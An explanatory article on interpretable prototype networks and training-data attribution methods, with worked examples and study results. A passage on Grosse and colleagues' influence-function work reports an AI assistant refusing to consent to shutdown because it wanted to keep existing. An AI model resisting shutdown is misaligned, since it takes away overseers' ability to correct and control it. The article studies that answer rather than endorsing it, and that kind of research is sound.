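Labels for features are often wrong or vague, so some researchers show the user a picture instead. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with stored parts of training photographs. Its explanations show the matching parts side by side, such as the bird's head next to a similar head from a training photograph. The network computes its species scores from these comparisons, whereas the searches for similar training text that accompany some language models can run after the answer has been produced.

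### How the network learns its patches

ProtoPNet begins with the layers of an ordinary image network, which turn the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid with a list of at least 128 numbers for each square. A prototype is another list of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each of 200 species ten prototypes. Each training photograph had a species label but no labels for heads, wings or feet.

The first stage of training adjusts the image network and the prototypes together to make this total small:

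L = classification error + λ₁ × (distance to own species) − λ₂ × (distance to other species)

Each distance is the smallest between any prototype of that kind and any square of the photograph. The λ₁ term pulls at least one square of every photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and the λ₂ term pushes all squares away from prototypes of other species.

At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers, with no matching picture. The second stage therefore replaces each prototype with the list for the closest square in any training photograph of the same species. Chen and colleagues proved that this replacement leaves a correct and confident prediction unchanged if the prototypes don't move far.

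The last stage adjusts the weights that connect prototypes to species. Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other, and training pushes the negative weights towards zero. A species' score then depends almost entirely on how closely the image resembles that species' prototypes.

The photograph shown to the user is the training image closest to a prototype that the network had already learned from many photographs. If that image had been missing, the user would probably have seen another, so its selection is not evidence that it caused the decision.

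### Why this species and not that one?

Given a new photograph, ProtoPNet finds the square closest to each prototype and converts the squared distance d into a similarity score:

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against the head of its own species (a squared distance of about 0.02) and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow (about 0.31).

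The score for a species is the weighted sum of its similarity scores. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 and the wing 4.392 against prototypes of the right species. Suppose that these were the only two prototypes, that a rival species also had one for the head and one for the wing, and that every weight was 1:

| Part | Red-bellied woodpecker | Rival species | Gap |
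|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Wing | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 10.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 |

This answers the contrastive question directly. The wing fits both species about equally well, and the head decides between them.

Real score sheets are harder to compare. Each species has ten prototypes, but they need not show the same body parts across species, so one species may have four prototypes of heads and another may have none. Some prototypes are also redundant. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) trained their own ProtoPNet for *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* and found 63 pairs of identical prototypes within species.

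The location of a match is also approximate. ProtoPNet draws a box around the most similar part of the photograph, but the numbers for each square depend on an area wider than the square, so something outside the box may have raised the score. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) is an attempt to measure this problem.

ProtoPNet loses little accuracy compared with ordinary networks. Chen and colleagues built it on six such networks, and its accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points above the original's to 3.5 points below. The best single ProtoPNet identified 80.2% of cropped photographs correctly. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised this to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes a user would have to look through. Chen and colleagues offered only examples as evidence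 that people could follow the explanations.

### Prototypes for mammograms

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to breast lesions. Radiologists describe a lesion's margin with terms such as circumscribed (sharply outlined), indistinct and spiculated (with thin spikes radiating from it, a warning sign of cancer). The researchers thought a prediction of malignancy without reasons would be of little use, because doctors recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being malignant. A doctor would need reasons to decide against one.

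The first attempt used ProtoPNet unchanged. It had high accuracy on the validation images but relied on parts of the mammogram that were medically irrelevant to the margin. The team had only 1,136 images, from 484 patients, and excluded more than half of them because their margin types were too rare or uninformative. The team could not collect many more, so a radiologist marked the informative part of the margin on just 30 of the images.

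Training then included a penalty for responding in the wrong place. Let Aⱼ be the map of similarity between prototype j and each part of a marked image. Let m be a mask that is 0 where the radiologist marked the margin and 1 everywhere else. The penalty for the image is

Σ ‖m × Aⱼ‖ over prototypes of the right margin type + Σ ‖Aⱼ‖ over all other prototypes

A spiculated prototype may therefore respond to the marked spikes of a spiculated lesion, but not to the tissue around them or to anything in an image of another type. Training also applied the penalty to images on which radiologists had marked only the whole lesion, with m set to 0 across the lesion. Barnett and colleagues averaged the nine best matches out of 196 grid squares instead of using only the best, which improved accuracy.

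The test set had 78 images. The first row of the table shows how well each network separated the margin types, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other rows show how much of the area with the strongest response lay in the right place. For the ordinary network, the figures in those rows come from two kinds of saliency map.

| Measure | With annotations | Plain ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
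|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Response inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45% and 53% |
| Response on the marked margin | 41% | 24% | 21% and 24% |

When training used both kinds of marking, nearly all of the response lay inside the lesion, with no loss of accuracy. This is the clearest benefit of the method, because a doctor can immediately see when a prototype matches healthy tissue. However, more than half of the strongest response fell outside the marked margin. The annotations also specified only which regions the network should use, not which features within them, so a prototype located on the spikes could be responding to their brightness.

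The model predicts malignancy from the three margin scores alone:

Malignancy = 6 × spiculated − 10 × indistinct − 16 × circumscribed

The model scored 0.84 on the same scale of 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists. With only 75 lesions, the margins of error overlap. The radiologists had more information than the model, but they worked on consumer-grade monitors and do not normally estimate probabilities.

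The three margin scores form a small concept bottleneck. Barnett and colleagues trained it sequentially, so information can still leak through the exact values of the scores.

### A head on a stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, pointed out that the explanations make sense only if what the network scores as similar also looks similar to the user. They tested whether the network could give high similarity scores to things that look different to people, and low scores to things that look alike.

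In one experiment, researchers made changes to a photograph that were too faint to see but caused ProtoPNet to match a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach. The network gave this match a higher similarity than it had given the real head, and it still named the species correctly. In a test on 200 photographs, the attack succeeded for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes 99.5% of the time with one base network and 93% with another.

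Nobody is likely to tamper with a bird photograph in this way, so the other experiment is more worrying. The researchers used JPEG, the standard way to shrink image files, to heavily compress all photographs of 100 randomly chosen species, and left photographs of the other 100 species unchanged. The difference is barely visible. A similar pattern could arise by accident in a hospital's data if one clinic, with its own scanner, supplied most of the cases of one disease.

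The trained networks identified 80 to 82% of test photographs when the same species were compressed as in training, but only 45 to 50% when none were. Photographs of the other species were identical in both tests, so accuracy on the compressed species must have fallen by roughly 60 to 70 percentage points. The networks had learned to recognise those species partly by compression traces, but the explanations showed users a head matched to a head and did not show that compression mattered.

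Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately altered photographs cut the success rate of the stomach attack to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 points. Compressing random training photographs from every species kept accuracy on uncompressed photographs within two points of the standard networks and made the similarity scores more stable, though not completely so. But designers can apply this remedy only if they already suspect that compression is a problem. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that such flaws, though easy to spot in bird photographs, are much harder to spot in medical images.

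### Can people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first study of ProtoPNet with people in *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations). They compared it with three other methods, using 50 online participants for each method and task. Few participants knew much about machine learning, and the researchers withheld the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

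In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73% of the correct predictions and 54% of the incorrect ones. Their judgement of the incorrect ones was no better than chance. Participants showed the same tendency with all four methods. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, because someone shown a reason for an answer tends to look for ways it fits.

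The second task reduced this bias by showing explanations for four possible species at once. On photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, participants chose the right species 54.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so the explanations were somewhat informative. But participants did better, at 71%, with GradCAM, a simpler method that colours the image regions that mattered to an ordinary network. The study did not run this task on ProtoPNet's mistakes, where users most need help. When the network explained by GradCAM was wrong, participants chose correctly only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing.

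Participants also rated how similar the matched pictures looked. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's scores, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.52. The reported significance levels imply only about ten data points for each correlation, so this is weak evidence of disagreement. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation was 0.06.

Kim, Meister and colleagues simplified the explanations by hiding the similarity scores and weights. Participants who saw these numbers could have added up the points to find the network's answer, but they still wouldn't have known whether it was right. The researchers acknowledge that bird experts might have done better. Even so, participants liked having explanations. On average across the methods, they wanted a network without explanations to be 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before they would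 choose it, with the larger margin for high-risk uses.

### Birds that look like cars

If a classifier's decisions depend on its stored pictures, replacing them with irrelevant ones should severely reduce its accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested this on ProtoViT, a more recent network of the same family. They replaced every bird prototype with the part of a car photograph whose numerical representation was most similar, then readjusted the final weights.

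Switching to car prototypes reduced the share of birds identified correctly from 84.5% to 77.8% in the first version tested, from 86.1% to 83.6% in the second and from 87.2% to 85.7% in the third. One network now justified its answer by matching a bird's eye to a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Another match was between black wings and black car doors.

The accuracy is less surprising than the pictures, because a prototype enters the calculation only as a list of numbers, and a car part with nearly the same numbers will have nearly the same effect. The proof by Chen and colleagues for ProtoPNet relies on a similar fact, since it limits how far a prototype may move, regardless of what the new picture shows. A picture is therefore much like a written label attached to a list of numbers, and designers can exchange it for a very different one without changing the predictions much.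 When the picture happens to show a bird's head, users assume that the network recognises heads.

The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the pictures mean what they seem to mean, even though the original prototypes do come from birds of the right species and nobody would ship a bird classifier full of headlights. Baniecki and Biecek also showed that someone with control over training can make a skin-lesion classifier change its answer when a small mark appears in the image, while the explanation points elsewhere. This classifier used PIP-Net, a related design that is immune to the swap with cars because it does not tie prototypes to stored patches. They expect concept bottlenecks to resist such manipulation better, because people fix the concepts in advance, but they did not test this.

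### Saying what the two patches share

Even an honest match leaves the user guessing. If a white pelican's head matches another white pelican's head, the reason could be the colour, the shape of the beak or something else. Nauta and colleagues proposed to put the reason into words. They make five altered copies of a photograph, each with a small change in hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture, and measure how much the similarity drops:

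importance of a property = similarity before the change − similarity after it

If changing the hue lowers a score from 4.0 to 1.5 and warping the shape lowers it to 3.8, hue has an importance of 2.5 and shape has an importance of 0.2. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set the strength of each of the five changes so that all of them shifted the network's internal numbers by the same amount on average.

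Some of the results contradict what the pictures suggest. One prototype shows red webbed feet, and a person would probably assume the webbing matters most, but according to the method, hue mattered most. The best matches from other species had red feet, webbed or not. Another prototype seems to show a red eye but mainly responds to dark and light stripes around the eye, and it also matches birds with black eyes.

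These checks are persuasive for the prototypes shown, but there is little wider evidence. Nauta and colleagues did not test the method with users. They say that the importance scores barely differ between training and test photographs, but the tiny p-values they cite would normally indicate that the scores do differ. The method can also report only the properties that someone thought to vary. Compression is not among the five, so explanations for the networks in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment might have mentioned texture and left the user to guess that compression was involved.

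Later designs build the clarification into the network. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) illustrates each prototype with several training patches, so that a user can see, for instance, that they all share a shade of blue. It was about as accurate as earlier networks. *LucidPPN* (2024) processes and displays colour separately from shape and texture. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users who find a prototype inconsistent sort its patches into two groups, and the network then splits the prototype in two.

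*DisParQ* (2026) asked participants how clearly all the pictures for a prototype showed the same thing. They rated its prototypes as significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's. Consistent pictures are easier to interpret, but if the pictures share both a red crest and a compression setting, people will notice only the crest.

*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, found only two studies that tested the methods' explanations on people, and one of those had two participants. In the other, by Nicolson and colleagues, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the predictions of a model based on ProtoPNet reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, but adding the explanations brought no significant further improvement.

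## Tracing an output to the training examples that influenced it

The pictures in ProtoPNet's explanations may not have affected its decisions. A stronger kind of explanation selects training examples by their influence. An example's influence is how the output would change if we removed that example and retrained the network.

Measuring each training example's influence by removing it and retraining the network is impractical, since a network with 50,000 training examples would need 50,000 retrainings. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted an older tool from statistics, the influence function, which uses the trained network to estimate how removing each example would change the output.

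### Estimating a removal without retraining

Training looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples:

R(θ) = (L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)) / n

The gradient of a loss, ∇L, lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. At the minimum of the average loss, R, the gradients of the individual examples' losses cancel out, so the gradient of R is zero. The Hessian, H, is a square table of R's second derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one entry of R's gradient changes as one weight changes. Together, the entries describe how sharply R curves, and so how much it rises when the weights move away from the minimum.

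Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves by some amount Δ, to the point where the pulls cancel again:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If Δ is small, the first term is about HΔ and the second is about ε∇L(z, θ̂). Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, undoes multiplication by H. It converts the pull of one example into the distance the weights travel before the other examples stop them. Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting movement by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the estimated change in that loss:

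change in loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive result means that removing z would increase the test loss, so z was helpful. Sign conventions differ between papers, so readers have to check each one. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score also marks an example whose removal would lower the model's confidence. But *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses positive scores for harmful examples.

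The smallest possible model shows how good the estimate is. Let the training data be the numbers 2, 4 and 9, let the model be a single number θ, and let the loss on a number x be ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 5, and H is 1. The gradient of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the formula predicts that removing 9 will shift the mean by −4/3, or −1.33. The real mean of 2 and 4 is 3, a shift of −2. Suppose also that the test case is 6, which gives the full model a loss of 0.5:

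| Number removed | Real shift of the mean | Estimated shift | Real change in loss on 6 | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.50 | +1.00 | −0.38 | −1.00 |
| 4 | +0.50 | +0.33 | −0.38 | −0.33 |
| 9 | −2.00 | −1.33 | +4.00 | +1.33 |

The formula correctly shows that the 9 helps the prediction and the other two numbers harm it, but its estimates of the sizes of these effects are poor. It gives the 2 three times as much harm as the 4, although removing either would reduce the loss by the same amount.

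Removing x shifts the mean by (5 − x)/(n − 1), but the estimate is (5 − x)/n because H still includes the removed example's resistance. With three numbers, the estimate is a third too small. With 1,000, it would be 0.1% too small, since each example would contribute little of the total resistance. The error in the last column would also shrink, because the formula treats the loss as a straight line, and this matters less when the shift is tiny.

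H is hard to compute for a real network because a million weights give a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by using repeated small calculations to approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test case's gradient. They then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example.

### The dogs that helped to identify a fish

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that correctly identified the same photograph of a fish. Each had learned from 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. One was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, set up to compare images pixel by pixel. The other was Inception, a large image network, with only its last layer retrained for the task.

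For the support vector machine, fish whose pixels were close to those of the test image mostly helped, dogs close to it mostly harmed, and distant images had almost no effect. For Inception, both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful. Some of the most helpful images showed dogs that the network represented very differently from the test fish, so a search for similar training images would have missed them. These dogs could help because the last layer learns a boundary between the two classes, and an image on either side can move it.

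Retraining only the last layer also made the formula more trustworthy, since a one-layer classifier has a single best set of weights. Koh and Liang also tested a harder case, a small network for handwritten digits that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential examples, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. Two choices in this test turned out to matter: the network had only 2,616 weights, and each retraining started from the trained weights instead of new random ones.

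### Accurate answers to another question

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on larger networks. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks, often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs. Accuracy also depended on the test case and on training settings unrelated to the example under study. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined these experiments and questioned how researchers validate influence estimates.

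*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the mismatch between the formula and real retraining into five parts. First, real retraining starts from scratch, whereas the formula describes a small move from the finished weights. Second, the formula needs a "damping" term, λ, to keep the calculation stable, and this holds the weights near their current values. Third, designers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining partly measures the effect of training for longer. The other two parts are the straight-line approximation and the shortcuts for computing H⁻¹. The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch.

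Bae and colleagues then worked out which question the formula does answer. It approximates the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ denotes the finished weights, f the network's prediction, and D how far a new prediction is from the old one. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data where they were, the second makes the network worse on z, and the third keeps the weights close to θˢ. The resulting proximal Bregman response function describes how the output would change if we made the finished network forget one example while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

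For each of several digit-reading networks, the researchers removed 20 randomly chosen examples one at a time and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three kinds of real change:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | Forgetting, as defined above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
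| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Correlations based on 20 removals are rough, so the individual figures in the first two columns mean little, but that roughness is unlikely to explain the contrast with the last column. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining without an example. They argue that this estimate is often good enough, for instance when a developer is looking for mislabelled examples. It is not good enough for a patient who wants to know whether the diagnosis would have been different without a certain record, because that depends on what the model would predict if it were retrained without the record.

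The reinterpretation is now standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, says the original form works poorly in practice and presents the reformulated question as the solution.

### Language models of up to 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled the method up from a previous maximum of about 300 million weights to 52 billion. They replaced H with an approximation that treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H would have a trillion entries. The approximation builds that part from two tables of a million entries each, one recording how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The approximation was about as accurate as the older, much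 slower method when both were judged on the forgetting question.

In one test case, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused and said it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages all shared short strings of words with the conversation but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to "existing under their own authority", and another was about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing".

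For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which the ship's computer, Hal, is sorry that the crew must leave. The second described a man close to death in a desert. Both passages shared few words with the conversation but had a related theme. Grosse and colleagues found the same trend towards abstraction in programming, mathematics and the influence of training text in one language on answers in another.

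The evidence doesn't support telling a user that the assistant refused because it had read about Hal. Influence was spread over many passages, so removing one would probably have changed little, and the researchers could search only part of the training data. Their calculations also covered only the first stage of training, and the refusal may owe as much to fine-tuning, a later stage of training on examples of good conversation. They concluded that the model's role-playing mostly imitates similar behaviour in its training text, and they saw no sign that it resulted from sophisticated planning.

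They also found that a passage had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A textbook page that names a disease and then lists its symptoms would therefore have little influence on the answer when a model is given the symptoms and asked for the disease.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later tested influence functions on several fine-tuning tasks and got consistently poor results in most settings. They attribute this partly to the approximations needed for such large models and to uncertainty over whether fine-tuning has reached a minimum. Their more fundamental explanation is that the formula measures how far the weights move, which need not correspond to a change in what the model writes.

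*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the approach of Grosse and colleagues to models trained in several stages. It also tests another of their simplifications, ignoring the attention layers that move information between words. In a very small language model, ignoring these layers lowered the accuracy of the estimates from 0.61 to 0.52.

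### Scoring a method by retraining on subsets

Researchers often use a less demanding test than removing one example at a time. They draw many random subsets of the training data, train a new network on each and record its output on the test case. They then predict each output by adding up the attribution method's scores for the examples in that subset. The correlation between the predicted and real outputs is called the linear datamodeling score.

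According to the influence formula, the 2 contributes −1 to the mean of the three numbers, the 4 contributes −0.33 and the 9 contributes 1.33. For the subsets {2, 4}, {2, 9} and {4, 9}, these contributions add up to −1.33, 0.33 and 1, while the real means are 3, 5.5 and 6.5. The correlation between the sums and the real means is exactly 1, even though the formula underestimated the effect of every removal by a third. A perfect score therefore means only that the contributions are in the right proportion.

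The same method can perform very differently on the two tests. In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) tested their own method on a small digit-reading network and reported a score of 0.49 on subsets, at least as good as the strongest rivals. However, the method's scores had a correlation of 0.022 with the effect of removing single examples. This second figure is more relevant when telling a user that a particular record influenced a particular diagnosis.

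One of those rivals was *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), probably the best-known method designed with the subset test in mind. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights, so that an example's gradient serves as its list of input features. Each list has one entry per weight, so TRAK compresses it with a random projection. It then applies a standard formula for the effect of removing an example from a linear classifier, and averages the results over several independently trained networks (100 in the version called TRAK₁₀₀).

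*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyzes mathematically how much error each step of TRAK adds. The removal formula adds hardly any. The linear approximation adds a lot, but TRAK can still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones, although too much compression can prevent this. A shortlist of influential examples may therefore be reliable even when their scores are inaccurate. The analysis covers only models with fewer weights than training examples.

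*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does much better by giving up most of the approximations. It fixes every random choice made in training, so that the finished network depends only on the data. Each training example gets a weight wᵢ, normally 1, and MAGIC calculates how fast the output f would change with each weight, following the effect back through every step of training. The predicted output without a set of examples S is then

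f(all data) − Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the examples in S

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes these predictions as near-perfect estimates of the effect of actually removing the data. One calculation covers every possible set of training examples, but only for one output. MAGIC must pass forwards and backwards through the entire training run for each output, so explaining 1,000 diagnoses would take roughly 1,000 such passes. The method in the 2026 paper is intended to share this computation across many outputs.

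Memory is less of a problem. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to decide what training data to collect for robots, explains that the software saves only occasional copies of the network and reruns the updates in between when needed. Training must also be smooth, meaning that the finished network changes gradually as an example's weight changes.

### One example against the randomness of training

MAGIC fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples because, when these are random, two runs on identical data produce different networks. Suppose flu's lead over meningitis for one patient varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and removing a certain record lowers the average lead by 0.05. Distinguishing this shift from chance would take about 3,200 training runs with the record and as many without it. A single retraining would reveal almost nothing about the record's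 effect, which may be why correlations with single removals are so low.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) includes the randomness of training in its definition of influence. Training on the same dataset can produce a range of outputs, some more probable than others. An example's influence is the difference between the distribution of outputs when the example is in the dataset and the distribution when it is removed. This difference can be measured by the change in the average or the variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

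These definitions can pick out different examples. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run, so a method that measures only averages would have missed it. The researchers found similar examples among handwritten digits and confirmed the effect by retraining.

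In the same paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the influence-function formula approximates an example's effect over a very long training run, even when the loss has no single minimum. This helps explain why the formula is sometimes useful in networks that violate the assumptions of its original derivation.

Whether to fix the randomness in training depends on what the explanation is for. A patient contesting a diagnosis needs an explanation of one particular network's decision, so the randomness should be fixed, as in MAGIC. A hospital deciding whether to drop a batch of records before the next training run needs the distribution of results across possible runs. Confusing the two can produce an explanation for a decision the network didn't make. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using Datamodels, a method that learns its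 scores from many networks trained on subsets of the data. For an ambiguous photograph, about 20% of those networks gave a different answer from the network under study, and the examples Datamodels chose seemed to explain the opposite answer.

### Errors along the training run

Methods that follow an example's effect through the recorded steps of training avoid the assumption that training has reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured where such methods still go wrong. The largest avoidable error was almost embarrassing. Existing formulas assume that each step simply follows the gradient, but most modern networks use AdamW, a procedure that remembers earlier gradients and rescales the step for each weight. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both with the real effect of leaving an example out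 of one training step:

| Network | Old formula, large steps | AdamW formula, large steps | Old formula, small steps | AdamW formula, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Image network, digits | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The figures are rank correlations, and "large" and "small" refer to the largest and smallest learning rates tested for each network. Most of the remaining error comes from treating the effect of each step as linear. That error grows with step size and accumulates over later steps, so scores are least reliable for examples the network saw early in training. Hardware noise added little error.

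The same study describes a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. Software that lists influential examples could use these estimates to warn users about the doubtful ones.

### Scores that someone wants to raise

Influence scores may eventually be used to divide payments among organisations that train a network together, such as hospitals that do so without sharing their records. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, show that a single participant can substantially inflate its measured contribution by adding a little artificial data to its own share of the training. This does not change the joint network's accuracy, and standard checks for suspicious updates do not catch it, but most honest participants are credited with less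 than they contributed.

The result shows that good accuracy is no evidence that these scores are free from manipulation, so an auditor who used them to find the source of a harmful decision could blame the wrong hospital. Because the scores rate whole participants on overall performance, the result doesn't show that anyone can place a chosen record at the top of the list for one diagnosis.

Training examples can also influence an output through details that people can't see. Koh and Liang used their formula to find changes to training images that would make the dog-and-fish classifier fail on a chosen photograph. The changes were invisible, so a user who looked at an altered image would see an ordinary dog or fish. For 57% of the 591 photographs the classifier had labelled correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to cause an error. Altering ten was enough for all but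 one of the photographs.

### What a list of examples can tell a person

Lists of influential examples are most useful when a decision depends on only a few examples. Koh and Liang trained a simple model on about 20,000 records to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data.

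For one such child, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The model's weights did not reveal this, since 14 of its 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. A doctor who saw this list would learn that the prediction depends on four records and deserves little trust. However, the fault was planted, and the formula works well for this kind of model.

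Influence estimates can also help find wrong labels. In a collection of emails, Koh and Liang switched the spam label on a random 10% of the training messages. Checking messages in order of influence, highest first, exposed the errors faster than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random.

Ordinary lists of influential examples are less informative. In Nematov and colleagues' test, the four most influential examples for a text message correctly classified as spam were nearly the same message. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that adding up separate scores has a similar weakness, because it counts near-duplicates repeatedly. They instead score a whole set of examples by how much more uncertain the prediction would become without it. This favours varied sets, but the score has no sign, so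 a user can't tell whether an example supported or opposed the prediction.

AIDE, the method of Nematov and colleagues, makes that distinction central. It sorts influential examples into four groups, according to whether they raise or lower support for the prediction and whether their label matches it. For the feverish, coughing patient with a diagnosis of flu, the groups might look like this:

| Group | Effect on the flu diagnosis | Label | Possible example |
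|---|---|---|---|
| Support | For | Flu | A flu patient with a fever and a cough |
| Support by contrast | For | Meningitis | A meningitis patient with a stiff neck and no cough |
| Oppose | Against | Meningitis | A meningitis patient with a cough and no stiff neck |
| Oppose by contrast | Against | Flu | A flu patient without a cough |

The dog images that helped Inception recognise a fish would fall under "support by contrast". AIDE shows the two supporting groups to a user who accepts the prediction, "support" and "oppose" to one who finds the case ambiguous, and all four groups to one who thinks the prediction is wrong. Within each group, it prefers examples that are influential, resemble the case being explained and differ from one another.

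In one test, a network classified a photograph of a fish as a dog. The training photographs of dogs that supported this answer and those of fish that opposed it all included people, while the fish photographs that supported it through their contrast with the test photograph did not. This suggested that the network had learned to associate people with dogs, and the researchers found that other misclassified fish photographs also included people. They could have tested this more directly by editing the person out of the photograph and running the network again.

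Nematov and colleagues also planted rules in the spam data, such as labelling most French messages as spam, and checked whether the chosen examples followed the rule. For French messages, 99% of AIDE's supporting examples did, compared with 93% for ordinary influence functions. For short messages with a question mark, the figures were 88% and 52%. The test may favour AIDE because AIDE weights resemblance four times as heavily as influence. A search for similar messages would also find French ones for a French message, and the study did not compare AIDE with such a search.

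All 33 volunteers who tried AIDE agreed that the contrast between groups helped them understand the predictions, and at least 80% rated AIDE as effective overall. They saw no other method to compare it with, and nobody measured whether the examples helped them spot a wrong prediction.

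## How Claude 3.5 Haiku settled on one diagnosis over another

Influential training examples can suggest where a model's behaviour came from, but they don't show how the model combined the facts of a particular case. In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tried to trace such calculations through labelled features. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. One of their prompts described a patient with two plausible diagnoses.

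The patient was a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were mildly raised. When asked for one other symptom to check, Haiku answered "visual disturbances". Its other likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. But the pain and the liver enzymes would also fit a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

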